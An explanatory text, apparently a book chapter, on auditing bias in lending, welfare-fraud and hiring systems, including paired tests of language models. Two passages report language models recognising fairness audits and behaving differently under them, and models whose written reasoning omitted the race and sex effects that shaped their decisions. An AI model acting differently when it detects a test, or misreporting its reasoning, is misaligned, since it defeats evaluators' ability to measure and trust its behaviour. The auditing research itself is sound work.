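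No statistical test can determine how much accuracy a lender should give up. If an alternative model had to be as accurate as the existing one, lenders would rarely adopt it, because developers have already tuned the existing model for accuracy. Researchers have often reported reducing disparities without losing accuracy, but the monitor found that some loss was common in practice. It would be better to agree on a limit, expressed in lost profit or additional defaults, before the search for alternatives begins.

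Neither side could measure accuracy for all applicants, because the training data included only loans that Upstart had approved and borrowers had accepted. An alternative model that approved good borrowers whom earlier models had rejected would not score any higher for it. The monitor also never checked whether Model 2 predicted risk less accurately than the existing model for some groups.

### The documents of an internal audit

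A company that audits itself needs records that let someone else check its work. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, divides an internal audit into five stages, each with its own documents. In the paper, "artifacts" are the records that developers produce as they work.

| Stage | Main work and documents | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
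| Scoping | Review the intended use and assess its likely social effects | Mostly, if the purpose is public |
| Mapping | List the people who build the system or are affected by it, and interview them | With affected people, yes; with staff, only if the company agrees |
| Artifact collection | Gather datasheets that describe the data and model cards that describe the model's performance | Only if the company releases them |
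| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rank the risks | In part, if the outsider can submit cases |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles, plan repairs and write a summary | An outsider can judge the risks but cannot order repairs |

The paper illustrates the process with an invented company and two invented client projects, so it explains how an audit should run but doesn't show how much bias a real audit would find. The strongest feature of the process is that staff write down what they intend before they know the results. Its weakness is that the same company chooses the principles, runs the tests and decides what to repair.

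### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam carried out many of these checks on a system for screening welfare applications. Caseworkers there refer suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening, so that fewer people would face an investigation and a larger share of investigations would find a real problem.

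The city had reason to be careful because an algorithm used by the national government had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam later gave its code and several versions of Smart Check to journalists from MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and an investigative non-profit, who published their findings in 2025. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis.

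The developers chose a type of model that shows how each input affects a score. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city consulted its data protection officer, the consultancy Deloitte and others, who approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop several inputs, including age. The council still opposed the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring every applicant was therefore disproportionate, but the city went ahead.

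The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. This difference should have raised doubts about the city's cut-off score of 0.56. If half of the training cases deserved the label, compared with 7% of new applicants, and nothing else differed, an applicant who scored 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving it.

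For its main measure of fairness, the city chose the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in the group. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much depended on that choice:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
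| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last. The city's measure, in the second row, divides the number of wrongful investigations by the number of applicants in each group, but only people whose applications were in order can be wrongly investigated. The figures imply that these people made up about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch ones. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, the city's measure would show no difference between the groups, but a non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order would have a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

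The city then ran the model on recent applications and had experts re-examine the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions for bias, a comparison organisations rarely make. Their mistakes more often disadvantaged women and Dutch nationals instead.

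To correct the bias against migrants, the developers reweighted the training data so that some cases counted for more than others. For example, suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are labelled as worth investigating. If each labelled Western case counts as 1.25 cases and each labelled non-Western case as 0.83, both groups contribute about 50. Swapping these weights for the unlabelled cases removes the link between nationality and the label. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to rely on inputs that reveal nationality.

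In tests, this nearly eliminated the gap in the city's chosen measure between Western and non-Western applicants. But the share of flags that were wrong differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants than before. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested for, also widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the correction might also leave bias against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

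In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants. In November the city ended the project, which had cost an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low, but considers the new bias harder to explain. The correction may have overshot because new applicants differed from the people in the training data. Chance may also have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but chance alone could easily produce that difference.

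The case supports checking for bias at every stage, because each check found something that earlier ones had missed. The test on recent applications revealed the bias against migrants, the pilot showed that this bias had reversed, and the journalists found the effect on parents. If the city had stopped at the pre-release tests, it would have been misled about the model's bias. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, now marked "out of use", still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

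But the checks also made the project look safer than it was. Several reviewers approved it, and the cut-off was badly chosen despite the mismatch between 50% and 7%. The technical tests could not resolve the council's objection that the city should not score applicants at all. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

When the project ended, the city went back to caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not tell whether the caseworkers did better than the model. It could have compared them directly by having caseworkers independently screen the same applications. Still, stopping was reasonable, because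 the model had failed to reduce investigations, which was the main reason for building it.

### When the parts come from different suppliers

Amsterdam built Smart Check itself and could inspect all of it. A hiring system, by contrast, may combine one company's CV reader with another's ranking model and a cut-off set by the employer. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) argues that the combination can discriminate even when each part seems unbiased on its own.

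Small disparities can also accumulate. Suppose an applicant must pass three filters from different suppliers, and group B passes each one at 90% of group A's rate. Each supplier can truthfully report an impact ratio of 0.9, which is above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. Across all three filters, the ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below the threshold.

The people responsible for a hiring tool's results often cannot investigate them. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that employers are legally liable for tools whose algorithms they cannot inspect, while vendors cannot see how their tools perform with each employer's applicants. Job platforms may hold applicant data that an audit needs but have no obligation to share it. Suppliers also update their parts of the system at different times, so an audit can go out of date even if the employer changes nothing.

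Aerospace engineers test for faults at the level where they occur, so a fault in the whole aircraft requires a test of the whole aircraft. Few AI auditors test whole systems in this way. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a finding that over 57% of responsible AI measures apply to the model and only 3% to the full system. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits of how a system's parts work together. Nearly two-thirds of those 58 proposed a method without applying an existing one.

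An employer can still send one set of test applications through the entire chain before buying, and repeat the test after every update. It can also require suppliers by contract to provide documentation and announce changes. The earlier stages are harder to check when one of the parts is a large language model, because the employer cannot count the groups in the model's training text or re-label a sample of it. But it can compare models from several suppliers, different instructions to the same model, and different cut-offs, which amounts to a small search for a less discriminatory alternative.

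## How do auditors test a system that is already in use?

What an auditor can learn about a system after launch depends on what they can access. Anyone can submit invented cases to a public chatbot. A regulator may be able to demand records of past decisions, and reporters occasionally obtain the model itself. Each method can show something different and can lead to different mistakes.

| Method | What the auditor does | What it can show | Typical mistake |
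|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Submits cases that differ only in a signal of group membership | Whether the signal changes the answer | Forgetting that the signal carries other information, such as social class |
| Test accounts | Creates matching invented users who differ in one stated trait | Whether a platform treats them differently | Blaming the platform for an advertiser's choice |
| Test advertisements | Buys advertisements aimed at the same audience and checks who sees them | Whether delivery differs by group | Comparing jobs that require different qualifications |
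| User reports | Collects complaints and looks for patterns | Problems nobody had thought to test | Treating the number of complaints as a measure of how common a problem is |
| Decision records | Compares decisions and outcomes between groups | Disparities among real people | Mistaking differences between applicants for bias, or the reverse |
| Inspection | Runs a disclosed model on chosen cases | Which inputs raise or lower scores | Inventing combinations of inputs that no real person has |

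### A paired test from names to estimate

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted a large field experiment on human recruiters to language models. Their test had four steps:

1. Collect 6,007 advertisements for entry-level US jobs at companies like those in the field experiment.
2. Invent four pairs of applicants for each advertisement. The two applicants in a pair have the same education, work history, age and sex, but one has a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.
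3. Show the model the advertisement and one applicant at a time. Tell it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
4. Compare the two answers in each pair.

This produced 24,024 usable pairs. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of them. In 953 pairs it invited only the applicant with the White name, and in 443 only the applicant with the Black name. The gap in invitation rates is therefore:

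(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, about 698 of the 1,396 split pairs should fall on each side. Chance would rarely move that number by more than about 40, so chance cannot plausibly explain 953. But four pairs share each advertisement, and a model may react similarly to all four. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly resampled whole advertisements and recalculated the gap, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

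The result shows that changing the name changed some decisions. It gives little evidence about bias based on other information in an application, because a system that deleted every name would pass the test. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from real applications. Impact ratios hardly changed, and a simple model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what remained.

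Paired tests need no cooperation from the developer and work on finished products as well as bare models. Harvey and colleagues tested Amazon's shopping chatbot with questions in different dialects, which they generated using dialect features that linguists have documented. This avoided the changes in tone and swearing that human rewriters had introduced into earlier pairs.

### Why hiring tests disagree

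Of the 14 models Gao and colleagues tested, only GPT-3.5 favoured White names. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear preference by race or sex. Every model received the same advertisements, applicants and instructions, so these differences must come from the models. The researchers suspect that developers reversed the original bias by training models to give acceptable answers. That is plausible, but the trend over time depends on a single model from before 2024.

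The choice of model does not explain every disagreement. Gaebler and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, including transcripts of video interviews. They gave each application eight identities and asked eight models to rate it from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates higher than White ones. One of the models was GPT-3.5, which, perhaps in a different version, had leaned the opposite way when it answered "yes" or "no" to short profiles instead of rating long applications.

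Rewording the instructions made little difference in the Texas study, even when the researchers translated them into another language and back. Adding realistic detail can affect the results much more. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks started with a simple hiring test in which instructions not to discriminate had kept bias low. They then added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not mention race or sex.

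Mentioning a historically Black college could also change decisions. A college's name suggests prestige and region as well as race, so the paired test alone could not identify the cause. The researchers searched the open models for the pattern of activity that distinguished Black from White applicants in a separate set of examples. When they neutralised this pattern, the gap between colleges shrank, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

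The choice of names can reverse a result. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models that turn whole texts, rather than single words, into lists of numbers. A search tool can compare these lists to find the résumés most similar to a job description. They added names to more than 500 résumés, selected the most similar 10% for each job, and checked whether names associated with each racial and gender group appeared equally often.

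| Names compared | Tests favouring White names | Tests favouring Black names |
|---|---|---|
| White names more common in text, in line with the US population | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| White and Black names equally common in text | 22.2% | 51.9% |

These percentages show how often a significant difference appeared, not how large it was. The first row is closer to what an employer's real applicants would experience, while the second comes closer to separating the effect of race from that of a name's familiarity. An auditor needs the first comparison to find out whether Black applicants lose out, and both to find out why.

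Some studies use too few names to separate the effect of a group from the effect of a particular name. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found small biases in JEV, a model for screening job applicants, but represented each group with only two names. Auditors can also include a résumé without a name to show whether a gap comes from a penalty or a bonus. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored résumés with names lower than the nameless version, and others scored them higher.

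Finally, an audit's result depends on what the auditor asks the model to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%, although many studies from the same period found that interview decisions favoured women. The versions differed in adjectives and job descriptions as well as in names, titles and pronouns. For example, a woman might be an "understanding" professional and a man a "technical" one. When the researchers varied these two sets of features separately, names, titles and pronouns explained between a third and three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. The adjectives and job descriptions explained the rest.

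### What tests of 2026 models have found

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found no reliable racial or gender bias in GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or two open models. They sent the models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. The models rated some applications individually, made yes-or-no decisions about others, and ranked some in groups of four. They planned 36 comparisons in advance. About two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the researchers applied a stricter standard to the whole set, which none of the comparisons met.

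A test may find no disparity because it is too weak to detect one. The researchers checked this by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. With additional data, they could rule out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in hiring rankings, but they could not rule out larger penalties in lending and triage. There was also weak evidence that the models rated Black names slightly higher, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale.

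The design of the test mattered at least as much as race did. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, although the difference between the two effects was uncertain. When four applications differed only in the names, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. To get useful rankings, the researchers had to vary the quality of the applications and rotate the names among them, so that no single request looked like an audit.

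The researchers also nearly reported a false finding. In one subset, reworded instructions seemed to reverse the racial gap, but the Black and White names were on different applications. The effect disappeared when the researchers compared names on comparable applications.

Auditors can also mistake random variation for bias. Models can give different answers to the same request, so auditors often compare the gap between groups with the gap between two repeated runs. But the highest and lowest of six scores will usually be further apart than the scores from two runs, even if all the variation is random. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) calculated that the expected gap is 2.25 times as large. An early draft of their paper had reported a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. After correction, some small differences between groups remained in hiring, where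 White male names scored lowest.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. Changing the name on a résumé left the facts in the summary largely intact but altered the evaluative language, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, these changes made decisions less stable in both directions, so an audit that compared only averages could miss them.

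The newest tests therefore do not support a general claim that current language models mark down Black or female applicants because of their names. When a preference appears, it more often favors them, which is also unequal treatment. An employer still has to test its own model with its own instructions and kind of applicants, because each of these can change the result.

### Test accounts and test advertisements

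Some systems react to users' profiles and behaviour, so auditors cannot test them by submitting a single document. They can instead create accounts that behave identically and differ in one trait. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta ran automated browsers whose Google profiles were set to "male" or "female". The browsers visited the same job sites and then collected the advertisements on a news site. Google showed an advertisement for coaching towards executive jobs paying over $200,000 to the "male" browsers 1,852 times and to the "female" browsers 318 times.

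The experiment found a difference but could not show who caused it. The coaching company might have asked to reach men, other advertisers might have outbid it for ads shown to women, or Google's system might have predicted that men were more likely to click. New accounts also lack the long history of real users, so the system may treat them differently from the people they represent.

Auditors who buy advertisements themselves can rule out the advertiser's targeting as the cause of a skewed audience. Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an advertisement, and Facebook then decides which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will respond. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran Facebook advertisements for different jobs with the same target audience and budget. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and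 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

Facebook reported viewers' sex and region but not their race, so the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina to build audiences of Black voters in some regions and white voters in others. They could then infer a viewer's race from their region. They also swapped the regions to check that geography did not explain the result. In another test, they made some pictures nearly transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Delivery remained skewed, so Facebook's system was reacting to the picture itself and not just to viewers' clicks.

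Jobs at a lumber company and a supermarket may require different qualifications, which men and women may hold at different rates. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann controlled for this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by comparing ads for jobs with similar requirements. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but most Domino's drivers are men, while Instacart has many more women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's ad than for the Instacart ad. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

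Similar tests have since led to rulings in Europe. In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness bought job advertisements on Facebook in Britain without targeting either sex. Men were 96% of the people who saw the advertisement for mechanics, and women were 95% of those who saw the advertisement for nursery nurses. The group repeated the test in other countries and used the results in complaints made jointly with women's rights organisations in the Netherlands and France.

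The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had unlawfully discriminated by sex in how it showed job advertisements to Dutch users. In October 2025 the French equality regulator, the Défenseur des droits, found indirect sex discrimination, recommended corrective measures and gave the company three months to respond. Neither body can force Meta to comply, but both treated tests by outsiders as serious evidence about an algorithm that the complainants had never seen. (In the US, Meta had already agreed to change its delivery system in a 2022 settlement.)

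A woman who is a mechanic cannot respond to a job she never hears about, and the system may then count her missing click as further evidence that women are not interested. This weakens the best defence of such a system, which is that it shows people advertisements they are likely to want, and that more men than women look for work as mechanics.

### Reports from users and crowds

Users sometimes notice a problem before any auditor looks for it. In 2020, Twitter users posted examples in which the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. The company tested the software on paired photographs and found that it departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. The company largely stopped automatic cropping, then offered prizes to outsiders who could find further biases.

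Other complaints turn out to be unsupported. In 2019 a software entrepreneur reported that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns, and others told similar stories. New York's financial regulator examined the issuing bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination by sex, because women and men with similar credit records had received similar terms. The couple's limits may well have differed by that much, but individual stories could not show how the bank treated women in general.

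In an organised crowd audit, many people judge possible cases of bias. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model play characters of different races, genders and political views who had to make everyday choices. They collected 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly. They showed 500 Americans pairs of cases from a sample of 306 and asked which case in each pair more urgently needed review.

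The participants gave priority to cases with high stakes or wide relevance, and to those in which every character from a group made the same choice, while the size of the disparity mattered less. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to sound an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look too fearful, while another found it realistic. Human reviewers can therefore raise concerns that a formula would not detect, but they can also overlook stereotypes they share. Because the researchers searched for disparities, the 506 cases cannot be used to estimate how common such behaviour is.

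### Records of real decisions

The Apple Card investigation depended on decision records. An auditor chooses which applications and dates to include, then compares the groups' selection rates and, where outcomes are known, their error rates. Records can reveal disparities that a paired test misses because they include the effects of everything in an application, not only the name.

Gaebler and colleagues showed that such a comparison can be ambiguous. They had GPT-3.5 rate the real Texas applications before changing any names. If a school had invited only candidates with the top score of 5, it would have selected women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. If it had also invited those with a 4, it would have selected White applicants more often. With a cut-off of 3, the groups' selection rates were nearly equal. The differences were uncertain because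 there were few applicants, and the candidates' qualifications could also have differed. The paired test helped separate these explanations by presenting the same application as coming from each group.

### Inside Rotterdam's fraud model

Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED examined a welfare-fraud model directly for *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). Rotterdam had used the model from 2017 to 2021 to score about 30,000 benefit recipients a year and decide whom to investigate. The reporters obtained its code, and eventually the trained model, through freedom of information requests. The city had also accidentally released the training data, which described 12,707 past investigations.

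The model used 315 inputs, including sex, age, language skills, family circumstances and caseworkers' impressions of the person. The reporters varied one characteristic at a time, reran the model and recorded how the score changed. They also built typical profiles, such as a single mother, to see how several characteristics together affected the score. Women, parents, younger people and those who did not speak fluent Dutch tended to get higher risk scores than otherwise similar people.

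The reporters ran this paired test on the model itself, so it could be much more thorough than one on a public website. They could run as many cases as they liked and see the exact scores, so they could detect even changes too small to trigger an investigation. But the model consisted of 500 decision trees, in which the effect of one input depends on the others, so being a parent might raise one person's score and barely affect another's. Changing a single input can also produce an unrealistic person, such as someone with no children who receives child support. The profiles and the training data helped the reporters keep their examples realistic.

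A higher score for women does not by itself prove that the model wrongly accused more of them. Proving that would require reliable information about who had broken the rules, and the training data covered only people whom the city had chosen to investigate. The inspection did show that the city had let sex and language skills affect who came under suspicion, which it would have had to justify even if the predictions had been accurate.

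### Finding the decisions that bias changed

An impact ratio cannot show whether bias affected an individual applicant's rejection. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposes re-scoring every application after replacing the applicant's protected characteristics, and any listed proxies for them, with those of the advantaged group. If the new score falls on the other side of the cut-off, the method flags the decision.

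In the call centre's district model, an applicant from the south scores 0.36 and is rejected. If the auditor treats home district as a proxy and changes it to "north", the score falls to 0.24 and the applicant gets an interview. The flag would mark every southern applicant who was rejected because of their address, including members of group A.

To use the method, auditors only need to be able to submit each case twice. Barach tested it on census records, treating an income above $50,000 as a job offer, and on the COMPAS data. Neither dataset contained hiring decisions. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score found 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group. These results are less impressive than they look, because Barach counted people as harmed if their decisions changed when the method re-scored them.

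The auditor must also decide which inputs are proxies, because the method cannot detect the influence of any proxy the auditor leaves out. Correcting the flagged decisions improved the impact ratio substantially, but not enough to meet the legal threshold, because inputs that counted as merit were also correlated with group membership. A flag is therefore a good reason to reconsider a decision, but a decision that isn't flagged may still be unfair.

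### Monitoring without false alarms

A system can change after it passes an audit, so an organisation may want to check it every week. Ordinary statistical tests are not designed for repeated checks. An auditor who checks accumulating data ten times, using a 5% test each time, has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Waiting for a fixed number of cases before testing avoids the problem, but the system may harm people in the meantime.

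Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues offer a solution in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023). The auditor starts with one imaginary euro and bets that the system favours group A. For each bet, the auditor takes one new applicant at random from each group:

- If the system invites only the applicant from group A, the auditor's money is multiplied by 1.4.
- If it invites only the applicant from group B, the money is multiplied by 0.6.
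- If it treats both the same way, the money does not change.

When the two selection rates are equal, the auditor is as likely to win a bet as to lose it and cannot expect to make money. A theorem about fair bets guarantees that the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every case and stop as soon as it reaches 20 euros, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

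At the call centre, where the selection rates were 80% and 60%, the auditor would win 32% of the bets and lose 12%. The auditor's money would reach 20 euros after about 70 pairs on average. If the rates were 80% and 76%, it would take about 1,300 pairs, even with the best choice of stake. A real auditor does not know the gap in advance, so the method adjusts the size and direction of each bet based on earlier results.

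This version tests for exact equality, and with enough data it would detect a gap too small to matter. An auditor who declared a limit of five percentage points should set the bets so that they make money only if the gap exceeds that limit. Selection rates are available immediately, but the auditor has to wait a year for any measure that depends on who stayed.

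## How much data and access does an auditor need?

An auditor who uses the betting test cannot know in advance how many applicants the test will need, but one who plans to test only once can calculate the number. Auditors often have more difficulty finding out which group each person belongs to and persuading a company to show more than its system's answers.

### How many people an audit needs

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for comparing two groups. When the groups are equal in size, it becomes:

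n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates the auditor wants to tell apart. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80% power).

The auditor needs 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group, to tell a 50% selection rate from a 40% one. Telling 5% from 4% requires 7.84 × 0.0859 / 0.0001, or about 6,700 per group. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases, but the gap between 5% and 4% is ten times smaller, and the formula divides by the square of the gap. A very selective employer is therefore much harder to audit than one that accepts half its applicants.

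Real groups are seldom equal in size. If the smaller group has the lower selection rate, the formula gives these totals for all applicants together:

| Selection rates | Two equal groups | Smaller group is 5% of applicants | Smaller group is 1% of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 770 | 4,000 | 19,000 |
| 5% and 4% | 13,500 | 64,000 | 305,000 |

Audits of combined groups often fall in the last column, because few applicants are, say, women over 60 from one ethnic minority. Checking many combinations also produces false alarms. Testing each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no characteristics at the 5% level would wrongly flag about 50 of them in a perfectly fair system. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% would roughly triple the number of people needed for each comparison.

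Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if a system rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members to show a statistically significant disadvantage, even if the system rejects every one of them. A fair system would reject all 35 about 2.5% of the time by chance. If a system rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten is enough, but only if the system rejects at least nine of them.

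Estimating error rates takes more data than estimating selection rates because each error rate covers only part of a group. An audit would need about 180 applicants per group to have 80% power to detect the gap in false positive rates in the first call-centre table (7.5% against 20%). The table has only 100 per group, and an audit of that size would miss a real gap this large about 44% of the time.

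Declaring a tolerance increases the required sample size again. If the auditor accepts gaps of up to five percentage points, the audit has to show that the true gap is larger than that, so the formula divides by the square of the amount above five points. For selection rates of 50% and 40%, the requirement rises from 385 people per group to about 1,540.

A small employer can pool several years of records, though the system may have changed during that time. Auditors can also submit as many invented applications as they like, but those cannot show how real applicants fared. If the numbers are still too small, the auditor should state the smallest gap the audit could have detected, because finding no significant gap among 60 applicants is very weak evidence of fairness.

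### When nobody recorded race or sex

These calculations assume that the auditor knows each person's group. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus et al., 2020) draws on interviews with 38 people working on or near algorithmic fairness. Some had no access to any personal data, while the law required others to collect demographic data and check for discrimination.

US credit law generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race, to make deliberate discrimination harder, but requires them to record it for mortgages. A car lender therefore cannot directly compare its approval rates by race, while a mortgage lender can. France does not collect racial statistics at all, as Dong and Wang (2026) note in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids processing data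 that reveal ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added a narrow exception for developers of high-risk systems who need such data to detect and correct bias.

Even where the law allows companies to ask about race or ethnicity, many people do not answer. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company theirs, and they may differ from the rest. People have good reasons for caution, since data collected to detect discrimination could leak or be used to discriminate.

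Auditors often estimate race from names and addresses instead. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with census figures on the race of people with a given surname and adjusts them for where the person lives. Suppose that 70% of people with a surname are white and 30% are Black, and that a neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 white Americans and 5 in 10,000 Black Americans. The probability that someone with that surname in that neighbourhood is Black is then:

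(0.30 × 5) / (0.30 × 5 + 0.70 × 1) = 68%

The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true because relatives often live near each other.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race to test a version that also uses first names. The method assigned each voter to the most likely group. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74% were Black, but it labelled 32% of all Black voters as white.

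Such errors mix the groups, which tends to make them look more alike. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. If the method confused these two groups as often as it did in North Carolina, and its errors were unrelated to approval, the measured gap would be about 13 points instead of 20.

In practice, the errors depend on where people live. The method tends to label Black people in mostly white areas as white, and white people in mostly Black areas as Black. Xin and colleagues compared typical car insurance prices, which varied by postcode. Black voters' average price was $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when the researchers used self-reported race, and $3.42 higher when they used inferred race. For Hispanic voters, inference made the gap slightly smaller. So an auditor cannot assume that the real disparity is at least as large as the measured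 one. *STRATA* (2025) cites a study in which these errors distorted measured gaps in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%.

Some of the error comes from assigning each person to a single group. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that Meta did this in its advertising system, with a 50% probability threshold. LinkedIn keeps the probabilities, so the person in the example would count as 0.68 of a Black member and 0.32 of a white one.

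LinkedIn staff describe how the company protects these estimates in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). The team that runs a ranking system encrypts its scores. The fairness team multiplies the encrypted scores by the race probabilities and adds up the results, but cannot read the scores. The ranking team then decrypts only the totals, and LinkedIn deletes the individual estimates. This protects members' privacy, but it cannot correct errors in the race probabilities.

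Dong and Wang argue that predicting gender from a name or face is illegitimate because it restricts people's freedom to determine their own gender. They still think it can validly measure discrimination against women, but not against transgender and nonbinary people, whom it misclassifies or leaves out. They would use it only where an audit could reduce discrimination and no other reasonable method would work.

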